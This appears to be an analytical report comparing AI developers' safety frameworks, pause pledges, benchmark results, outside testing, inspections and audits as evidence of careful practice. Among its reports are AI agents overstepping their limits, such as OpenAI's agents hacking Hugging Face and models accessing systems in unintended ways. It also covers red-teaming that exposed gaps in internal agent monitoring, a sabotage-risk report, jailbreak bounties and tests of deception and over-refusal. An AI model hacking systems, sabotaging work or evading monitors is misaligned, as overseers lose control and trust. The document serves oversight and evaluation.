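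Anthropic made the clearest change and explained it most fully. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025, it would pause the training of more capable models if it lacked the required safeguards. For models that already needed stronger protection, it made a softer promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

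Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

SaferAI quotes a clause in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 turned this exception into the general rule. It also overstates the old promise, which it describes as a commitment to acceptable levels of risk regardless of what other developers did.

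Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it has built or is about to build. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development.

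*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports a rather negative initial reaction to the new policy. It confirms that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but adds that the company did not lower any safeguards already in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a company can keep its current protections and still disappoint people who chose to work for it or support it based on what it said it would do later.

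OpenAI kept more of the original wording. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI still says it will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest danger level before the company has adequate safeguards. But the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and gives the company's leadership the final decision, including on "accepting residual risks". An outsider therefore can't predict from the text when OpenAI would stop.

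The reviewers say that Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its framework effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. SaferAI's comparison found that the company can now consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors when it decides whether to deploy a model. The revision also removed details. One danger threshold, which had mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, now refers only to accelerating it from "historical rates". The old version named three councils that oversee decisions, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes.

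Meta wrote its earlier framework to fulfill the commitment it had signed in Seoul. In that framework, Meta promised to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous version", the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. The institute's reviewers gave Meta credit for its provisions on loss of control, but said that it had backslid on pausing.

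In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, on behalf of the industry, made an argument similar to Anthropic's, saying that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. The argument has some force, but every company can make it. If each measures its risk against what others do, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

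By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development together, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support it. The condition is that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A company that expects others to refuse can safely make such a promise, because it doesn't expect to have to keep it.

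### What a revocable promise can signal

In the earlier example, a reputation for care was worth 10 to a company, publishing a policy cost 1, and a company caught breaking its policy lost 30. Suppose a company can avoid losing the 30 by rewriting the policy first, but loses 6 because people trust it less. A careless company that expects to rewrite its policy as soon as it becomes inconvenient then loses 7 in total, which is less than the 10 it gains from a reputation for care. It therefore makes the same promises as a careful company, and outsiders can't use those promises to tell the two apart.

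Now suppose that a company loses 12 by rewriting its policy. The careless company would lose 13 in total, so it does better not to promise. A careful company might also have to rewrite its policy, perhaps because its competitors are moving faster. If it puts the chance of this at one half, it expects to lose 7 (1 plus half of 12), and still promises. A revocable promise can therefore distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but only if the public punishes revision heavily.

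The punishment so far seems to have been light. Anthropic drew strong criticism but kept first place in the Future of Life Institute's next index. The punishment also probably gets lighter as more companies revise their pledges, because each can point to the others. Legitimacy theory predicts this kind of change, since what the public accepts from a company depends partly on what similar companies do.

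Companies also benefited from the promise before they withdrew it. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, so for almost two and a half years people could take the idea of a pause into account. It then changed the pledge before the situation it was worried about had arisen. Outsiders never learned whether it would have paused when doing so would badly hurt the company, which is the information a pause pledge would have given them. The pledge was never tested by the power shift that Patell and Guest warn about.

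However, a company may revise a policy because it has learned something. Anthropic's 2024 revision dropped a three-month schedule for comprehensive testing because the schedule had forced teams to favor frequent tests over more thorough ones. A promise that could never change would preserve early mistakes like this, and careful companies might refuse to make it.

How a company changes its safety framework is some evidence of its motives. Anthropic records the differences between versions and published extensive reasoning for version 3.0, whereas SaferAI had to find Google DeepMind's and xAI's changes by comparing documents. But Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. Requiring a year's notice would strengthen the promises, because the company could no longer drop a commitment as soon as it became burdensome.

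Version 3.0 also added promises that are easier to check than the old pledge. Anthropic will publish a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months, and anyone can see whether it appears on time. The policy also sets strict conditions for outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, will see reports with almost no redactions, and can publish criticism. These are installment costs in the CSET scheme because the company bears them over time.

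The policy requires external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much that readers cannot judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions apply. The policy also describes its new safety goals as public aims "against which we will openly grade our progress", rather than hard commitments.

Outsiders may not find out if Anthropic breaks the new policy, because detection depends largely on the company. Anthropic will commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. If an employee reports a serious breach and Anthropic confirms it, the company promises to tell its board, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

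### When publication becomes a legal duty

Two laws now refer directly to safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and to cover the risks from models they use only internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the AI Office.

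New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, presenting them as laws already in force or due to take effect. It also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The law is a simpler explanation for that improvement than the companies' wish to repair their reputations or stand out from competitors.

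When publication was voluntary, a framework at least set a company apart from those without one. Once the law requires every large developer to publish, having a framework shows only that the company obeys the law. Cybersecurity risk statements lost value in the same way after the SEC's 2011 guidance. Readers of a framework then have to look for what the company promises beyond the legal minimum.

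The minimum may not be very precise. The EU code passages that Future of Life Institute (2025) sets beside the companies' frameworks call for "appropriate" safeguards throughout a model's life and "adequate" cybersecurity protection, so two companies could comply with very different levels of care. Eleven of the 16 White House signatories had published no evidence on cybersecurity. The code may lead some of them to document their protections, but the public will not necessarily see the documents.

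The lack of a published framework does not prove a breach of EU rules. Mistral, the leading European developer, had published none by mid-2026, but it could have sent one to the AI Office privately. Mistral told Axios that businesses using its open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need.

Before SB 53, a company that broke its framework risked only its reputation. The law adds fines, and a regulator with the power to investigate makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach. If a law raised the chance of being caught above the 30% threshold in the worked example, keeping a specific promise would become a better signal, even though a duty to publish would make publishing one a worse signal.

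But the maximum fine of $1 million is small for the largest developers. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 1,500 times as large. The same fine would be a tenth of what IBM said it spent building its model, so the law may deter a small developer more than a large one.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will pause" takes on a legal risk that a company writing "we may consider pausing" avoids. Careful companies might then choose vague language on their lawyers' advice, which would lower their SaferAI scores even if their practices stayed the same.

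A developer can also keep separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the 2026 version of the policy says that the company addresses SB 53's definitions in separate documents. SaferAI rated the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If regulators enforce only the compliance document, the promises that matter most to outsiders will still depend on Anthropic's concern for its reputation.

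## Outside tests and inspections of what developers do

Raters of safety frameworks, like the experts behind the AI Safety Index, rely largely on what companies write. Outsiders can also question a model directly, test it before release, or inspect the company. A developer can't improve the results of these tests and inspections by writing a better document, so they are AI's closest equivalent to the Toxic Release Inventory.

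### Benchmarks run by outsiders

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring a model's replies. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected scores in May 2026 from four projects that other organizations run.

HELM Safety, from the Stanford center that produces the transparency index, combines five tests. HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. SimpleSafetyTests uses plainly harmful requests, AnthropicRedTeam uses hostile probing, and BBQ measures social bias. XSTest tests whether a model is helpful as well as harmless. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, grade the replies on every test except BBQ.

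AIR-Bench, which the same center hosts, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories based on regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of requests it appropriately refuses. TrustLLM, from 45 research institutions, uses more than 30 datasets to measure truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, averages scores from six tests on its dashboard, and lower scores are better. The tests cover attacks on AI agents, hazardous virology questions, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deception and harmful behavior in text-based games.

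| Company | Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
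| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

None of the four projects had results for Meta's flagship, Muse Spark.

Anthropic and OpenAI are in the top four on every benchmark, and Mistral is last on all of them. The order of the other companies varies widely between benchmarks. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench have a rank correlation of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

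Alibaba leads HELM Safety and Z.ai leads AIR-Bench, although the institute's experts gave both companies a D- overall. Alibaba also earned no points for evidence on risk in Stanford's transparency index. A company can evidently publish nothing about its risk tests and still release a model that refuses most harmful requests, so not publishing this information is weak evidence that a company's model behaves badly.

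AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. XSTest can reveal this problem, and Z.ai's model scored 0.46 on it, far below the next lowest, Google's at 0.75. Excessive refusal may not explain that score, because Z.ai's model also had the lowest score of the eight on SimpleSafetyTests, which an overcautious model should pass easily.

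Some of the averages are misleading. Google's model scored 0 on BBQ, which counts an answer only if it exactly matches the expected one, so answer formatting is a more likely cause than prejudice. Google's HELM Safety average of 0.87 excludes this test. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and drop Google from joint fourth to seventh. Google's AIR-Bench average is lower than its score in each of the benchmark's four areas, which is impossible for an average, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

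Alibaba has no score on the dashboard's test of attacks on agents, so its average omits that test. Every company tested except Anthropic and OpenAI did badly on it. If Alibaba had matched Z.ai's result, its average would have been 59.6 and it would have ranked below Google.

A single test can be more informative than an average. For the virology test, experts chose questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. The dashboard's figures appear to show the share of these questions that each developer's model answered: 42% for Anthropic, 44% for xAI, 84% for OpenAI, and at least 98% for the other five. xAI did about as well as Anthropic, and Google about as badly as DeepSeek, which would have been hard to guess from their reputations or system cards. However, the test may miss safeguards outside the model, such as OpenAI's monitor for dangerous biology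 conversations.

At best, a benchmark shows how one version of a model responds to one set of prompts. It can't show whether the company protects the model's weights, watches how its own staff use the model, or would delay a release after a bad result. A developer can also train a model on a public test. The Future of Life Institute recommends treating benchmark results as a floor rather than a full picture of harm.

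### The safetywashing objection

An accurate score on a safety benchmark may still measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and the computing power used in training. Developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

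For example, suppose that every tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points to a benchmark, whatever the developer does about safety. A careless developer that uses 100 times as much computation as a careful one starts 20 points ahead. The careful developer might gain 5 points from better safety training and still finish 15 behind. A high score would be expensive to imitate, but the expense would separate developers by wealth rather than by how careful they are.

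*Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety research by goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability. The six tests on the CAIS dashboard are meant to meet this standard. According to the Future of Life Institute, their scores correlate only weakly with capability, and they measure traits, such as honesty and restraint, that do not automatically improve as models grow.

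In the 2026 scores, Z.ai's model does better than Google's on AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and the dashboard, although Google's is more capable by most measures. Capability therefore cannot fully explain these rankings. This rough check doesn't refute the objection, because a correlation that is strong across dozens of models may disappear among eight recent flagship models.

Some of the dashboard's scores may still reflect capability rather than care. On the test of overconfidence, the four US companies with scores did best, followed by the three Chinese companies and then Mistral, roughly the order one would expect from capability alone. On harmful behavior in text games, by contrast, xAI did best by a wide margin and Mistral narrowly beat Anthropic. Results that don't follow capability deserve more weight as evidence of care, though eight models are too few to settle which tests are unaffected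 by capability.

### Tests before release

Outside evaluators who work with a developer can adapt their tests to its model, and they often get a version without the usual safeguards. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found for the four companies that gave details of such testing.

| Company and model | Outside parties | Access | Payment | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
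| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release versions, including the model's full reasoning for some tests | Not stated | Evaluators may publish after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Up to three weeks, with versions not trained to refuse | Offered to all, but some decline | Pre-release findings need OpenAI's approval |
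| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Up to three weeks, with safety filters off | Yes | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Versions not trained to refuse | Not stated | Not stated |

Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests. xAI's system card does not specify any, and the institute found no public mention of any by Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

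Participation in outside testing is some evidence that a developer takes care, but it is not purely voluntary. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators unless they have shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or cannot find evaluators after a reasonable effort.

Payment makes independence harder to judge. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an evaluator's results. It lists only METR and the two government institutes as having neither financial ties to OpenAI nor a material commercial dependence on it. It lists Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular only as having no role in its governance. Apollo also worked for Google and Meta, and SecureBio and Irregular also worked for Meta. These evaluators have few possible customers, which gives them a reason to avoid offending any of them, even if no payment depends on the results.

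The developer's control over publication matters at least as much. Google and OpenAI each have the final say over what their system cards report about outside tests.

Outside tests that end just before a model's public release come too late to address risks from its earlier use inside the company. OpenAI told the institute that a model with strong hacking skills could pose such risks, for example by sabotaging research. OpenAI's outside evaluators finished after the company had already deployed GPT-5.5 broadly among its own staff, whereas Meta's finished before broad internal use.

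A developer may also change the model after the tests. Google said it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety evaluations and the release, and did not mention them in the model card.

None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Such a review would check whether the company ran its tests properly and interpreted the results fairly. Outside testers mostly add their own results, so readers still have to trust the company about the much larger number of tests it runs itself.

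Some companies also pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many harmful questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards on a set of biology questions. Both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. xAI's program covers ordinary security bugs but excludes the behavior of its models. These programs are evidence that a company is looking for flaws, but the public cannot tell how many it has found.

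Government institutes do not need developers' money, but their results may be even less public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a US executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. The resulting framework is voluntary and concerns models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House finalized it in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the next month.

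Testers that are independent of developers can still be subject to political influence. The US testing center is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such reporting could give an administration more influence over the tests if it wanted to help or punish a particular company.

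### Inspections inside companies

Inspectors need access to a company's systems and staff to find out whether it applies safeguards to its own work, because testing a model cannot show this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given METR such access.

According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent three weeks examining some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing the AI agents it uses internally. He found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and none seriously undermined the main claims in its published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

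Inspectors can also investigate after something has gone wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI planned to give the investigators two days on its premises, then twice invited them back to look at more data. The extra visits made the findings more reliable, but they show how much an inspection depends on the company's consent.

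Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outsiders with deep access to OpenAI found gaps in its monitoring of internal AI agents. OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

These findings could make Anthropic and OpenAI look worse than developers that have admitted no inspectors, because inspections make faults known. Suppose two developers each have ten serious weaknesses, and one admits inspectors who find six and publish them. After repairs, that developer has four left, while the other still has ten. A rater who counted known faults would count six for the inspected developer and none for the other, and would wrongly rank the inspected developer lower.

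A developer that expects raters to lower its score for faults found by inspectors has a good reason to refuse inspection. Raters can reduce this incentive by comparing faults only among companies that have had similar inspections, and by treating the absence of an inspection as missing information rather than evidence that a company has no faults. They can also give companies credit for fixing faults, ideally after an outside party has confirmed the fixes.

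Admitting inspectors is a stronger signal of care than publishing a policy, because a careless developer would expect inspectors to find more problems. The signal weakens if the developer decides what inspectors may examine, how long they stay and what they may publish. A careless developer could then show them only its best systems.

### The external auditors due by the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They set the date at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

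The promise comes from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
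- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies must also form the internal team and announce a timetable for the technical controls by the end of December. They have until January 31, 2027, to set minimum internal standards for those controls, so they may hire their auditors a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

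All six companies promised to hire an auditor, so outsiders will learn little from the hiring itself about which company is most careful. The auditors' reports would be more useful for comparing the companies, if the findings are made public. The accord says that models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways. It followed disclosures of such incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and legitimacy theory explains this timing well.

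Illinois's SB 315 describes in more detail what an audit should involve. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the outcome. The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

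But the Illinois auditor will check whether a company has met its legal obligations on its safety framework, not whether the framework is good. SaferAI gave the median framework 18%, so a company could comply fully with a weak framework. The accord's wording is more promising because it covers whether controls work.

To produce evidence of practice, an auditor would have to test a company's controls rather than confirm that documents describe them. Suppose a company requires approval each time an employee gets access to a model's weights. The auditor could pick 300 cases at random and check each for an approval. If none were missing, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all cases lacked approval.

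The auditor, not the company, would have to choose the sample. The audit would also need to cover models the company uses only internally and risk tests whose results it has not published. Otherwise, the company could steer the auditor toward its strongest work. To compare companies, auditors would have to apply the same standard to each, whereas the January deadline concerns each company's internal standards.

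Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of its deadlines is for publishing their findings. Private reports could still lead a company to fix problems, but outsiders would learn only that it had hired an auditor.

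## How far disclosure scores agree with judgments of practice

Among the eight companies in both Stanford's 2025 transparency index and the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, those that publish the most generally also get the best safety grades from experts. But most of this agreement comes from three companies, and it weakens when test results replace the experts' grades.

### Eight companies on two lists

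The transparency scores in the table are out of 100 and come from Wan and colleagues. The expert grades are averages from the Future of Life Institute, on a scale where an F is 0 and an A is 4.0. The ranks compare only these eight companies.

| Company | Transparency score | Rank | Safety grade | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
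| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | | | | | | 18 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of companies. Here it is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. Two unrelated rankings of eight companies would agree this well less than one time in 40. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 0.96. The transparency paper also gives lower totals for Anthropic and Meta, but using them would not change any company's rank.

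The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its winter 2025 grades in November 2025, so they are closer in time to the transparency scores than the summer grades are. They cover seven of the eight companies, because Mistral joined the index later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led, followed by xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The squared differences in rank sum to 16, which gives a rank correlation of 0.71. The summer grades give 0.75 for the same seven companies, so the ratings did not agree more closely when the gap between them was shorter.

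### What the correlation hides

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places on both lists. Among the other five companies, the correlation with the summer grades is only 0.2. For the winter grades, the correlation among the other four is −0.4, but that figure means little because their averages ranged only from 0.98 to 1.17.

The result also depends on which companies are missing. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs have the three highest transparency scores, and none of them has a safety grade, because the institute concentrates on companies with the most capable models. It is possible to work out how much they could matter:

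| Where the experts might have placed IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs | Correlation over 11 companies |
|---|---|
| First, second and third | 0.92 |
| Fourth, fifth and sixth, just behind Google | 0.67 |
| Ninth, tenth and eleventh | −0.28 |

Low grades for the three are quite plausible. None of them is among the 12 companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI rated, and the experts grade frameworks as one domain and plans for extreme risks as another. But a low grade would not necessarily mean carelessness, because a company that builds small models has less reason to plan for a catastrophe.

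### Two disclosure ratings that disagree

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* also rates companies on what they publish, and it does include IBM. Frontier Model Forum members took its top six places but ranked in the middle of the transparency index. Six companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Points for evidence on risk, out of 10 | White House score (%) |
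|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 53 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 80 |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 77 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | 67 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 83 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 67 |

The correlation between the transparency and White House scores is −0.26, but it rises to 0.31 when IBM is excluded. The gap in time between the ratings does not explain the disagreement. The White House study used evidence up to the end of 2024, and the correlation is even lower, at −0.38, when the May 2024 transparency scores are used.

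The two teams are also unlikely to approach companies differently. Two of the White House study's four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the transparency index, and the study's method is based on that of the index's first edition.

A better explanation is that the ratings cover different subjects. The White House indicators barely cover training data and computing power, where forum members fall furthest behind in the transparency index, and give more weight to safety work. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for testing every kind of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

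If this explanation is right, the two ratings should agree more when they cover the same topics, and among the five forum members they do. These companies' White House scores correlate at 0.79 with their points for evidence on risk and at 0.31 with their total transparency scores.

IBM does not fit the pattern, because it has the most points for evidence on risk but the lowest White House score of the six. The White House team looked only for material that companies had already published, whereas IBM wrote its own report for the transparency index in 2025 and could answer each question directly. Asking companies directly can greatly affect how much they disclose. The White House study found no public evidence on the security of model weights for 11 of 16 companies, while the transparency index found that 8 of 13 disclosed how they protect their weights. Wan and colleagues attribute part of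 the improvement to new disclosures that their index prompted.

Forum members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but membership itself explains very little of this gap. Companies could earn two points for sharing information through a forum. All 16 earned one of them by belonging to a government consortium, so forum membership could add only the other, worth about 3 percentage points.

Ratings that focus on safety correlate much more strongly with each other. Across the eight companies that have both, White House scores and SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks correlate at 0.86. SaferAI's ratings correlate at only 0.54 with the transparency scores, across six companies. All three depend on companies' own documents, so agreement seems to depend more on what subject the ratings cover than on whether their makers say they measure disclosure or practice.

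Raters of corporate responsibility disagree for similar reasons. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance ratings in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Differences in how agencies measured the same attribute accounted for 56% of the divergence, differences in which attributes they covered for 38%, and differences in how they weighted attributes for 6%.

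The AI ratings show both of the larger problems, differences in measurement and differences in scope. Two teams assessed the security of model weights and got different results, while training data is covered by one rating and omitted from the other. The ratings have too few companies in common for anyone to calculate reliably what percentage of their divergence comes from each source.

### Shared evidence

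Transparency scores and safety grades agree partly because the experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index read many of the same kinds of documents as the Stanford team. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

Information sharing is also one of the six domains that make up the overall safety grade, but averaging the letter grades for the other five puts the eight companies in the same order, so the correlation stays at 0.79.

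A company's rank may depend more on whether it answers the institute's survey. The five companies that returned it for the winter edition (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Z.ai) took the top five places. For the summer edition, Meta replied and xAI did not, and the five that answered again took the top five places. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The survey can explain at most part of these changes. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and the experts criticized xAI for showing no sign of a meaningful safety team. A careful company may be more willing to answer questions about safety. Still, a company's willingness to respond to evaluators probably affects its rank on both lists. Alibaba, Mistral and xAI ignored the Stanford team's provisional scores and did not return the institute's summer survey. DeepSeek, which engaged with Stanford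 but not with the institute, has the largest difference in rank of the eight companies.

DeepSeek's release of its model's weights may also contribute to that difference. DeepSeek earns a transparency point for open weights and others for describing the model. The Safety Index treats the same release as a weakness because users can remove the model's safeguards.

Raters also borrow from one another. The institute graded safety frameworks using indicators developed by SaferAI and evidence SaferAI supplied, though the institute's own experts decided the grades. Five companies have both a SaferAI rating from December 2025 and a summer 2026 safety grade. The two rankings differ only in the order of Google and Meta, and have a correlation of 0.9. The institute also draws on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, and two of its four benchmarks come from the Stanford center that produces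 the transparency index. If several of these ratings favor the same company, they are therefore not independent opinions.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Cho, Guidry, Hageman and Patten, 2012), a study of *Newsweek*'s green ranking, shows that agreement between disclosure scores and judgments of practice can be misleading. Among the 92 US firms in the study, the worse environmental performers disclosed more and had better reputations.

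The researchers could see the problem because they had data on performance. Disclosure and reputation agreed in that sample, so someone who compared only those two might have concluded that both were accurate.

### Replacing the grades with test results

The current harms domain of the AI Safety Index includes benchmarks that outsiders run, so it should depend less on company documents than the other domains.

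Across the nine companies in the summer index, the grades for current harms and information sharing have a rank correlation of 0.82. Letter grades produce many ties, so tied companies each get the average of the places they share. For example, OpenAI and Google tie for second and third place in both domains, so each has a rank of 2.5. The figure is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, because the simple formula for rank correlation is not exact when there are ties.

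Among the six companies outside the top three, the correlation falls to 0.32. Meta has the best information-sharing grade of the six, a D+, but only a D- for current harms. Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI all have a D for information sharing, but for current harms Alibaba and Z.ai have a C- and xAI has an F.

However, the current-harms grade reflects more than test results. On the published averages, xAI's model at least matches Google's on all four benchmarks, yet Google has the higher grade, a C. The grade also covers watermarking, privacy, military use and real incidents. Google has a watermarking system for text and images, while the institute found none at xAI. The grades may therefore be fair, but they depend partly on what companies say about themselves.

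Benchmark scores avoid this problem. They exist for every company in the summer index except Meta, and seven of those companies also have transparency scores. In the table, a positive correlation always means that more open companies tend to have safer results.

| Benchmark | Transparency score (7 companies) | Information-sharing grade (8 companies) | Information-sharing grade, outside the top three (5 companies) |
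|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| TrustLLM | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| CAIS dashboard | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The first column compares disclosure with behavior most directly. All four of its correlations are positive, but none exceeds 0.56, and with seven companies a correlation below about 0.79 could easily be due to chance. The transparency scores of the same companies correlate at 0.95 with the experts' current-harms grades. Replacing Google's doubtful AIR-Bench average with a value that fits its scores in the benchmark's four areas would raise the first two figures in the AIR-Bench row to 0.65 and 0.53. Even then, the transparency scores would correlate much more strongly with the experts' grades than with the benchmarks.

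One possible reason is what Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon call a rater effect, in which a rater's overall opinion of a firm influences its scores in each category. Across the eight companies with benchmark results, the current-harms grade correlates at 0.89 with the information-sharing grade but only at 0.53 to 0.71 with the benchmarks. Experts who admire a company's openness may be more generous about its other practices. But the pattern could also arise because the current-harms grade covers incidents, privacy rules and other matters that the benchmarks don't. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, which makes a rater effect harder to test for.

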